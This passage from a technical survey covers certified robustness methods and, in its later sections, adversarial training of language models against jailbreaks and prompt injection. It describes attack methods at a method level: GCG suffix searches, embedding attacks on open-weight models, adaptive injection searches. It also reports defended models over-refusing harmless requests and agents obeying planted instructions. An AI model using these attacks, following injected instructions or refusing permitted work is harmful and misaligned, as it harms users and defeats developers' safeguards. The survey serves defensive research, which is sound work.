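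In De Palma's method, CC-Dist, the student matches the teacher's internal features, the values just before the final layer. The certified part of the loss is CC-IBP, which resembles MTL-IBP but averages margins instead of losses. Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point but certified accuracy stayed about the same. The teacher's robustness matters, since ordinarily trained teachers gave worse results.

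De Palma also compared students with their teachers, which have the same architecture. Certified accuracy here covers only the first 500 test images:

| CIFAR-10 budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

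At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy is 23 points lower than the teacher's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only about five points lower. The student's worst-case accuracy is known to within a point or two, while the teacher's could be anywhere from almost zero to 41.6%. A developer who expects few attacks would probably still prefer the teacher.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. The student, AD-CERT, learns to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the unaltered one, and the rest of the loss comes from an IBP bound. It reached certified accuracies of 65.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.8% at 8/255 and 28.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was lower than that of CC-Dist in all three settings.

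When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist in their own software, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.8%, below the 64.4% that De Palma reported. They used a different teacher and the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. Tuning also makes it hard to tell how much distillation contributes. In their search, Kaulen and colleagues found a SABR network with 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy at 2/255, almost the same as CC-Dist. On Tiny ImageNet, their best MTL-IBP network had 30.7% certified accuracy, higher than either distillation method, although CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy.

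SortNet, an architecture from 2022, holds the record at 8/255, ahead of all these methods. It certifies 40.4% of CIFAR-10 test images, with a clean accuracy of 54.8%. None of its outputs can change by more than the largest change to any input. An attacker can therefore reduce the margin between two outputs by at most 2ε, so a correct prediction with a larger margin is certified. This restriction seems to hurt at smaller budgets. At 2/255, SortNet certifies 56.9% of images, about eight points below the best ReLU networks, and its clean accuracy is only 67.7%.

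## Variants that certify a distribution or a randomised classifier

Attack-based training relies on a search that may miss the worst input, and training on bounds loses much of the clean accuracy. Two other variants keep the search but also provide a proof. Distributionally robust training changes the inner maximisation so that gradient steps can solve it, and its proof bounds the average loss on any data distribution close to the original. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the trained classifier's inputs, and its proof applies to the majority vote over the noisy copies. Adversarial training can make that vote more robust.

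### A penalty in place of a budget

In PGD training, the attacker can change an input freely within the budget and not at all beyond it. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the attacker make any change but subtract a charge for its size. The inner maximisation becomes

φ(z₀) = sup over z of [ loss(z) − γ · c(z, z₀) ]

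Here z₀ is a training example, z is an altered version of it, and sup means the highest value. The cost c is usually the squared ℓ2 distance between the two inputs, and the label stays fixed. γ is the penalty per unit of cost, so a higher γ means a weaker attacker.

The problem is easy if the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. The loss then has limited upward curvature, and the charge adds downward curvature that grows with γ. Once γ exceeds L, the expression in brackets has a single peak, which gradient steps reach from any starting point. Unlike with PGD, the remaining error can be bounded when the search stops. The true maximum exceeds the value found by at most ‖gradient‖²/(2(γ − L)), where the gradient is that of the bracketed expression at the stopping point.

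The linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) shows the calculation. Its logistic loss has L = 5.25/4, or about 1.31, so γ = 2 is large enough. The attacker does best by moving the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) some distance r directly against the weights, which gives

log(1 + e^(2.29r − 0.6)) − 2r²

The peak is at r = 0.298, where the loss has risen from 0.44 to 0.736 and the charge is 0.178, so φ = 0.736 − 0.178 = 0.558.

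ReLU networks don't meet the condition. In the one-input network from earlier sections, the loss has a sharp valley at δ = −0.5, and no value of γ makes the problem concave there. Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general. They recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces ReLU's kink with a curve.

Training otherwise resembles PGD training. For each example, the developer takes gradient steps on the input to increase the penalised loss (15 steps in the experiments), then updates the weights using the altered input. This takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Danskin's theorem applies because the inner problem has a single peak. Sinha and colleagues prove that training converges to a point where the gradient of the average φ is close to zero.

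### A bound over nearby data sources

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other by moving its inputs. With the squared ℓ2 cost, a distance of ρ = 0.01 lets an attacker move every input by 0.1, or only a quarter of them by 0.2. The distributions within ρ therefore include all those that an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of √ρ per input could produce, as well as those produced by concentrating the attack on the most vulnerable inputs. They also cover unintended changes, such as those from a slightly different camera, if the changes are small enough.

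The certificate follows from the definition of φ. For any change, the loss on the altered input is at most φ(z₀) + γ · c(z, z₀). If the average cost is at most ρ, the average loss is at most the average of φ plus γρ. The developer knows φ only on n training examples, so the theorem adds a sampling term. With a probability of at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of those examples,

worst expected loss within ρ ≤ γρ + (training average of φ) + εₙ(t)

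If the training data consisted only of the linear example, the first two terms would be 2ρ + 0.558. At ρ = 0.01 they give 0.578, a little above the true worst case of 0.525. At ρ = 0.089, the cost of the attacker's best move, they give 0.736, which equals the true worst case. Sinha and colleagues prove that the bound is always tight at the level of robustness the training examples achieve.

This is a population claim because the left side averages over all the data a source could produce and covers every source within ρ. The claim bounds loss, but developers usually care about errors. For example, a loss bound of 0.2 allows an error rate of up to 29%. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) works with the worst-case error rate directly, avoiding this loose conversion.

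The sampling term is a more serious problem. It has to cover every setting of the weights at once, and it grows roughly with √(d/n) for a network with d weights and n training examples. With a million weights and the 60,000 MNIST training images, √(d/n) is about 4.1 before constant factors. A loss bound above 0.69 puts no limit on the error rate. Sinha and colleagues concede that the term may make the bound too large for security-critical uses. They left it out when they plotted their certificate for an MNIST network against its worst-case test loss.

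The guarantee is also limited to small shifts. A larger ρ requires a lower γ, since otherwise γρ dominates the bound, but the penalised loss loses its single peak if γ falls below L. At the γ that Sinha and colleagues chose for MNIST, the penalised loss was concave for 98% of the training examples. When they halved γ, it was non-concave for more than 10%. Where the penalised loss isn't concave, the search may stop below the maximum, and the computed φ then understates the true one. In their tests, the method matched or beat PGD training against imperceptible changes and did worse against large ones. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves a robustness certificate for test data, but the certificate typically requires a training budget larger than the certified budget, and too large a training budget can harm performance on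 unaltered inputs.

An auditor can't compute the population bound from the weights alone. Several facts about the training matter:

- **The penalty and the smoothness.** Any γ gives a valid bound, but the auditor needs one above L to compute φ reliably. Measuring the curvature at each training example, as Sinha and colleagues suggest, checks this only approximately.
- **The sample.** The auditor needs the training examples, and evidence that they are independent draws from the source in question.
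- **The choice of model.** The sampling term allows for any choice of weights within a class fixed in advance. If the developer tried several architectures or changed the limits on the weights after seeing results, the term has to cover those options too.

A separate test set makes the audit easier. The first two terms, computed on test examples, bound the average worst-case loss on those examples without a sampling term. If nobody used the test set to choose the model or γ, Hoeffding's inequality extends the bound to the source distribution. With 10,000 test inputs and losses between 0 and M, this extension adds only about 0.012M to the bound at 95% confidence.

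### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, called the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier from it. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to give when every number in x receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If that class has a probability p above one half, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

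R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. An attacker who changes the input moves the centre of the noise, but the old and new distributions of noisy copies still overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues proved that the base classifier whose vote falls fastest is a linear one with its boundary perpendicular to the change. Its probability for the original class drops to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/0.5), which is 0.75 after a change of 0.3 and reaches one half at 0.64. Earlier proofs by Lécuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues gave smaller radii. No proof can give a larger radius than Cohen and colleagues' without using more information about the base classifier than its vote.

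On a 32×32 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers simultaneous changes to all colour values only if each changes by at most 0.64/√3072 = 0.0116, or about 2.9/255, which is less than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

The formula assumes that all the other votes could go to one rival class. If they are spread over several classes, a longer formula that uses the runner-up's probability gives a larger radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this second formula can also certify inputs for which p is below one half. For example, with σ = 0.5, a leading class at 45% and a runner-up at 15% give a radius of 0.23.

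The theorem holds for a base classifier of any size and architecture, but the radii are useful only if the classifier can recognise very noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 28, more than 40 times the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives figures with and without such training for a version of smoothing that uses uniform noise and certifies ℓ1 changes (the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes). On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy is 69.8% with noise training and 10.2%, about the same as guessing, with ordinary training.

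### Failure probability and sampling cost

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so certification estimates it. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues works as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for p that is wrong with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
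4. If the limit is above one half, put it into the formula and return the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the certified radius is about 0.63 instead of 0.64. With 900 votes out of 1,000, it is only 0.56. The number of copies also caps the radius, because even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1. With 100,000 copies, the cap is about 3.8σ.

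Each certificate thus has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so about ten in 10,000 could be false. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that a lower failure rate would need many more copies. The second claim seems too pessimistic for most inputs. In the example with 90,000 votes, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

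One counterexample within the radius shows that a certificate is false, but it does not refute a claim about 10,000 certificates with failure probability α = 0.001, which allows for a few such failures. An auditor should also draw new noise, because the 0.1% failure rate no longer holds if the developer repeated the procedure and reported only the largest radii.

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image on one graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) calculates that the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 hours at that rate. It trains a second network to predict the vote and calibrates its radii once on held-out data. This is faster, but such calibration usually limits the failure rate across inputs from the same source, which is weaker than limiting it for each input.

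### Only the smoothed classifier has the certificate

A single pass through the base classifier has no guarantee, and an attacker may be able to fool it with a tiny change. To get the certified behaviour, an operator must classify many noisy copies of every input and take a vote. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

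Even then, the theorem concerns an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. An attacker who stays within the radius can't change the winner, but may be able to reduce its share to just over one half. A finite vote then can't identify the winner with enough confidence, so the system abstains. Apart from the small failure probability, the certificate rules out a confident wrong answer, but it doesn't guarantee a right one.

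An implementation can also break the proof's assumptions. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which rounding errors produce false certificates, and proposes a sound procedure. It also describes a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards. The samples in a certification run would all agree, but they would not show what the classifier predicts later.

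Changes to the voting rule need equal care. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) re-examines AuditVotes, a published method that filters the noisy copies before counting their votes. The AuditVotes theorem calculates the radius from the candidate's share of the retained copies, but its proof concerns the share of all copies that pass the filter and vote for the candidate. If half the copies pass and 90% of those vote for the candidate, the first share is 0.90 and the second is 0.45. At σ = 0.5, the formula would give a radius of 0.64 for the first share and no certificate for the second.

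*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) notes that smoothing certifies robustness only in the space where the noise is added. Equal radii therefore support different claims if one comes from adding noise to a sound wave and the other from adding noise to features computed from it.

### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Training on noisy images improves the average vote, but a robust classifier also needs a strong vote near the boundary. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore trained against attacks on the smoothed classifier. Their method, SmoothAdv, draws one to eight noise samples for each training image and uses a method such as PGD to search for a change that lowers the average probability of the correct class over those samples. It then updates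 the base classifier on the altered image with the same noise added.

The attack has to average the correct class's probability over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm. Suppose that probability is 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another. The average is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. Averaging the two losses gives 1.20, mostly from the second copy. An attack on that average can keep raising the loss by pushing the second copy's probability from 0.1 towards zero, even though the base classifier already gets that copy wrong and the vote hardly changes. Cohen and colleagues tried averaging the losses and found it ineffective.

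The proof for a SmoothAdv model comes from certifying the finished smoothed classifier with the same procedure as before. The training itself proves nothing, and its search can miss the worst input change, like any other attack search. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it doesn't optimise for a stable vote under noise.

The gains were large. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10:

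| ℓ2 radius | Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv with pre-training and unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 18% |

No single model achieves all the figures in a column. For CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues searched 640 combinations of settings and reported the best model at each radius, so the figures are somewhat optimistic for new images. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2.0.

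### Denoisers and noise levels that vary

Most recent methods put a denoiser in front of the classifier. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues showed that an off-the-shelf diffusion model can remove most of the noise in one step, so an ordinary pretrained classifier can supply the votes. The certificate still holds because the theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as the base classifier.

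The denoiser makes mistakes, however, and produces images unlike those the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, address this with another form of adversarial training. They draw random noise for each training image, adjust it by a gradient step so that the denoised image becomes harder to classify, and train the classifier on the result. The attacker here controls the noise and leaves the image itself alone. On ImageNet, this did better than training on randomly drawn noise:

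| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser and pretrained classifier | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| Classifier also trained on random noise | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% |
| Classifier also trained on adversarial noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each of their ImageNet figures has a margin of error of nine or ten points. They certified 500 images on CIFAR-10, where their method reached 54.6% at a radius of 0.75, compared with 51.9% for SmoothAdv. At a radius of 0.25, SmoothAdv was ahead, by 74.9% to 69.6%.

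A fixed noise level σ suits some inputs and radii better than others. Low noise keeps the base classifier accurate but limits the radius it can certify. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ for each input. The original theorem doesn't allow this, because an attacker's change to the input could also change the chosen σ. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The failure probabilities of the two certifications add up, so each is allowed half of the total, α. The proofs have been formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

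On ImageNet, this method certified 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% of images at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, more than the best earlier method with variable noise. But an off-the-shelf classifier with a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at all three radii, certifying 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. The fixed-σ classifier's certified accuracy fell to zero at a radius of 2.0, where the variable method certified 17.0%. Choosing σ raised the certification time from 14 to 23 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

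Progress is hard to follow because papers use different baselines and measures. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports beating all its baselines on CIFAR-10 with 44.3% at a radius of 0.75, but this is about ten points below Hedayatnia and colleagues' figure. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses the structure of a pretrained network's internal features instead of a diffusion model. It reports much higher figures on CIFAR-10, 84.5% at a radius of 0.25 and 78.2% at 0.5, but remains behind the diffusion methods on ImageNet.

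Many papers also report the average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that always predicts "cat" has an unlimited radius on every picture of a cat and is wrong on everything else. They also found that training methods had raised the average by increasing robustness on easy inputs while reducing it on hard ones. Certified accuracy at a radius taken from the threat model is harder to inflate.

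### How the guarantees compare with certificates from bounds

| | Distributionally robust training | Randomised smoothing | Bounds such as IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof limits | Average loss over all sources within ρ | Changes to the answer on one input | Changes to the answer on one input |
| Model it covers | The network, if its loss is smooth | The vote over noisy copies | The network itself |
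| Usual measure of change | Squared ℓ2 distance, averaged over inputs | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
| Chance of a false result | e^(−t), over the draw of the sample | Usually 0.1% per input, over the noise | None, if the verifier is sound |
| What an auditor needs | Weights, sample, model class and how the developer chose the model | Weights, σ and the voting code | Weights |
| Work per input | A short gradient search | 10,000 to 100,000 passes | About two passes for IBP, minutes or more for branch and bound |

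We can compare smoothing with training on bounds by converting ℓ2 radii to ℓ∞ budgets. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. At that radius, the best of all the models Salman and colleagues trained certified 68.2% of test images, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. This is more than the 65.1% certified by the best ReLU network trained on bounds in 2026, although some of Salman and colleagues' models used extra images. A budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. At 1.75, their best model certified 25%, well below SortNet's 40.4% at 8/255. The conversion understates what smoothing certifies, because the same radius also covers much larger changes to single pixels.

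Neither kind of certificate shows that an answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. Smoothing would certify this classifier everywhere. They add that an input an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, so an operator can't use a certificate to determine whether an input has been attacked.

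## Adversarial training of language models

The methods described so far all need a perturbation set that someone can define precisely, usually every change up to some small size. Attacks on large language models rarely fit such a set. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model gives a harmful answer its developer trained it to withhold. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for the user.

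A jailbreaker has no original input to stay close to. Developers want the model to withhold harmful content whatever the prompt (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*), so the perturbation set is in effect every possible text. For prompt injection, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can't change the user's request but can add instructions to the data.

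Searching for the worst text is also slow. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. PGD can't search them directly because it makes small continuous changes to its input, and tokens are discrete. A standard alternative, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to pick promising token swaps and then tests them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one string of 20 tokens.

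The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or injection attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, and researchers report it instead of robust accuracy. The counterpart of clean accuracy is how well the model still does ordinary work, including how many harmless requests it answers.

### Training on prompts found by a search

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, follows the PGD recipe most closely. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. GCG looks for a suffix, a string of tokens after the request, that makes the harmful answer more likely. The weight update then lowers

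log p(harmful answer | attacked request) − log p(refusal | attacked request) − log p(good answer | harmless request)

The first two terms make the model refuse despite the suffix. The third trains it on ordinary conversations, because without them it learns to refuse everything.

The perturbation set consists of suffixes up to the length used in training, though protection may extend to longer ones. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Fu and colleagues that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones. Paraphrases are outside the perturbation set. In tests reported in *MixAT* (2025), GCG never succeeded against a model trained with R2D2, but persuasive paraphrases succeeded on 65% of harmful requests and jailbreaks written by people on 45%. The model answered only 34% of a set of harmless requests,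 compared with 99% for the same architecture without the defence.

Some of that refusal is a reaction to how a request is worded. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that the R2D2 model refused harmless commands such as "Tell me a story" but answered politely worded questions, including harmful ones. The harmful requests in its training data were nearly all commands.

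### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over tokens. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and these can change by tiny amounts. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), works as follows:

1. Convert the n tokens of a harmful request into n embeddings.
2. Take ten gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely, keeping the change to each embedding within an ℓ2 budget of ε.
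3. Update the weights with the same three-part loss as R2D2, using the altered embeddings in place of the suffix.

Finding one adversarial example takes 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and the whole training takes at least 299 times less computation.

This perturbation set contains hardly any text except the original request. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.41 times that length apart, which is at least 14 times ε, so the search usually can't reach another token. It also can't add tokens, because n is fixed, so the set contains no requests with an added suffix.

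Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether CAT protects against real prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it made all the models they tried more robust on average to text attacks, although PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, still often succeeded against two of them. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a comparison of only four models, all trained from the same base model, so the correlation is weak evidence about other models or other attacks.

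The embedding budget is a realistic threat model for attackers who can download a model's weights, because they can feed it altered embeddings directly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes such an attack on Llama 2, which succeeded on every request tested after about nine passes on average. Users who can only send text to a company's servers can't do this.

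### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation deeper into the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) uses PGD to alter the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, at four layers spread through the model. Each layer has its own ℓ2 budget, and PGD alters activations only at prompt positions. As in CAT, PGD looks for changes that make a harmful answer more likely, and training then teaches the model to refuse despite them.

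The researchers reason that later layers represent more abstract features, so a small change there might correspond to a large change in wording. But nobody knows which texts, if any, produce the altered activations, and a real jailbreak may produce activations far outside the budget.

The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, first with ordinary refusal training and then with perturbations of both embeddings and activations:

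| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The final model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Training took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. On an older Llama model, R2D2 took more than 700 times as much computation as this method. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways to jailbreak the final model by hand.

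### Mixing texts and perturbations

MixAT combines paraphrases with embedding changes. In half of the training batches, it paraphrases the harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then runs the embedding search around the paraphrase. In the other half, it runs the search around the original request. Its perturbation set is therefore a sum of the two sets, in which a paraphrase is combined with a small change to the embeddings. Training on paraphrases and embedding changes separately covers only the union of the two sets. On Llama 3 8B, at least one of the test attacks succeeded on 37.5% of requests after separate training and on 25% after MixAT.

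Generating new attacks during training matters for language models, as it does for image models. When the researchers prepared all the adversarial examples in advance against the original model, the figure rose from 25% to 52.5%. Adding some GCG suffixes to the mixture lowered it to 15%, but training took almost 13 hours on one graphics card instead of under two.

Hu and colleagues re-tested these methods with a new attack. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to generate prompts that would naturally come before a given harmful answer. The table compares results for Llama 3 8B. "Broken" means that at least one attack succeeded on the request:

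| Training | Broken, *MixAT* tests | Harmless requests answered | Broken, re-test | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 48% | 88% | 46% |
| LAT | 40% | 64% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT with GCG | 15% | 48% | 77% | 46% |
| DAT (Hu and colleagues) | – | – | 36% | 46% |

The two tests used different harmful requests and different judges of harmfulness, so the new attack may not explain all of the change. But without the new attack, MixAT would have looked strong in the re-test, since no other attack succeeded on more than 4% of requests. The large drop in answered harmless requests also matters, because a model that refuses more of everything will resist more attacks.

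Hu and colleagues blame the training data, arguing that earlier methods searched thoroughly around a few hundred harmful requests but missed natural wordings elsewhere. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates 16 prompts for each harmful answer with the diffusion model and runs CAT on them. Raising the number of prompts from 1 to 16 reduced the new attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. DAT also needs the embedding search. Without it, adding random variations to the prompt broke the model on 88% of requests. This comparison favors DAT because the strongest test attack is the method that generated its training prompts.

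Hu and colleagues also prove a bound, but it can't support a population claim in practice. Suppose the worst-case loss never exceeds M, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones by at most τ in total variation, averaged over harmful answers. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of prompts.) Then the average worst-case losses on the two sources differ by at most 2Mτ. However, nobody can measure τ for natural language, and the theorem needs the exact inner maximum, which the search only approximates. The experiments also set the embedding budget to infinity and limited the search only by its number of steps, so the training has no defined perturbation set to specify in a claim.

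### Prompt injection

To train a model against prompt injection, developers usually plant an instruction in the data of an ordinary task and teach the model to complete the task as if the instruction weren't there. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), the methods differ mainly in their loss. StruQ trains the model on correct responses, while Meta-SecAlign trains it to prefer a correct response to a hijacked one. The paper also describes a common two-stage practice, in which the developer first runs an automated attacker against the original model and then trains on the injections the attacker found.

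Such training looked very effective until attackers adapted to it, so the attack success rate depends as much on the attacker as on the model. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools such as email. A search by Nasr and colleagues, which kept refining its injections against the defended model, succeeded in 96% of cases. They also trained a language model as an attacker, and it broke StruQ in every case they tried. It also broke Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence that redirects harmful internal states towards refusals, on 100% of requests. Another learned attack, in *Learning to Inject* (2026), succeeded against the largest Meta-SecAlign model in only 22% of cases, although fixed templates failed completely.

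Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with early work on images, where training on weak or precomputed attacks also failed. Chen and colleagues therefore put the search back into the training loop. For each batch, their method does the following:

1. Take a task with its data, and borrow an instruction from another task to serve as the injection.
2. Have an attacker model generate eight rewordings of the injection, run the current model on each, and have a judge model score how far it followed the injection. Keep the best one and repeat 30 times, for 240 attempts in all.
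3. Insert the result at the start or end of the data.
4. Update the weights so that the model prefers the original model's response to the clean task over its response to the injected instruction.

They tried embedding perturbations as a search method that needs less compute, but did not find them effective against injections. The full method took 18 hours on 16 GPUs for a model with 8 billion parameters.

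The loss changed too. Let the odds be the probability of the correct response divided by that of the hijacked one. Both Meta-SecAlign and SecPO minimise

log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = β · [log(model's odds) − log(reference odds)]

Meta-SecAlign and SecPO both compare the trained model's odds of following the user rather than the injection with reference odds from the undefended model. Meta-SecAlign computes the reference odds on the injected input and SecPO on the clean input. Suppose the model being trained has odds of 1, so it is as likely to follow the injection as the user. If the undefended model's odds are 1/8 with the injection and 1,000 without it, then with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.59 for Meta-SecAlign and 1.10 for SecPO. The model already improves on Meta-SecAlign's reference odds but is still below SecPO's, so SecPO's gradient with respect to the log odds is about one and a half times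 as large.

The table shows the success rate of an adaptive search with up to 800 attempts per case, on instruction-following tasks:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Search in the loop, old loss | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Search in the loop, SecPO loss | 12.3% | 13.3% |

For Qwen, the researchers reused the injections found against Llama, which may explain Qwen's much worse result in the second row. With the new loss, precomputed attacks worked almost as well as fresh ones. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate for Qwen fell from 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign to 8.8%. The lower figure is 7 of 80 cases, so with sampling error alone the true rate could be roughly 4% to 17%. Average scores on six ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

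This is the best published result of its kind, but its perturbation set covers only part of the threat. The result assumes that the system correctly labels every piece of text as trusted or untrusted, and the main tests exclude attackers who use the model's weights. The attacks that still worked mostly presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In more than half of the 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent also finished what the user had asked for. Chen and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved.

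The harm to ordinary work can also be hard to see. *RAISED* (2026) reports that earlier training-based defences made agents skip steps that an authorised task needed, particularly steps that a tool's output pointed to. One benchmark tests for this by requiring agents to change their plans in response to data. The SecPO model scored 71.7% on it, the same as the undefended model, while Claude Opus 5.0 scored 70.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus's lower score to excessive refusals.

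Large developers now do the same at much greater scale. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) covers automated attacks on its browser agent. In 2026 OpenAI built an attacker model, GPT-Red, into the training of its production models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning against a varied group of defender models that learned at the same time. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, a model from four months earlier, on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. That could mean a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, and the difference matters when an attacker can try thousands of times.

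### Certificates for text

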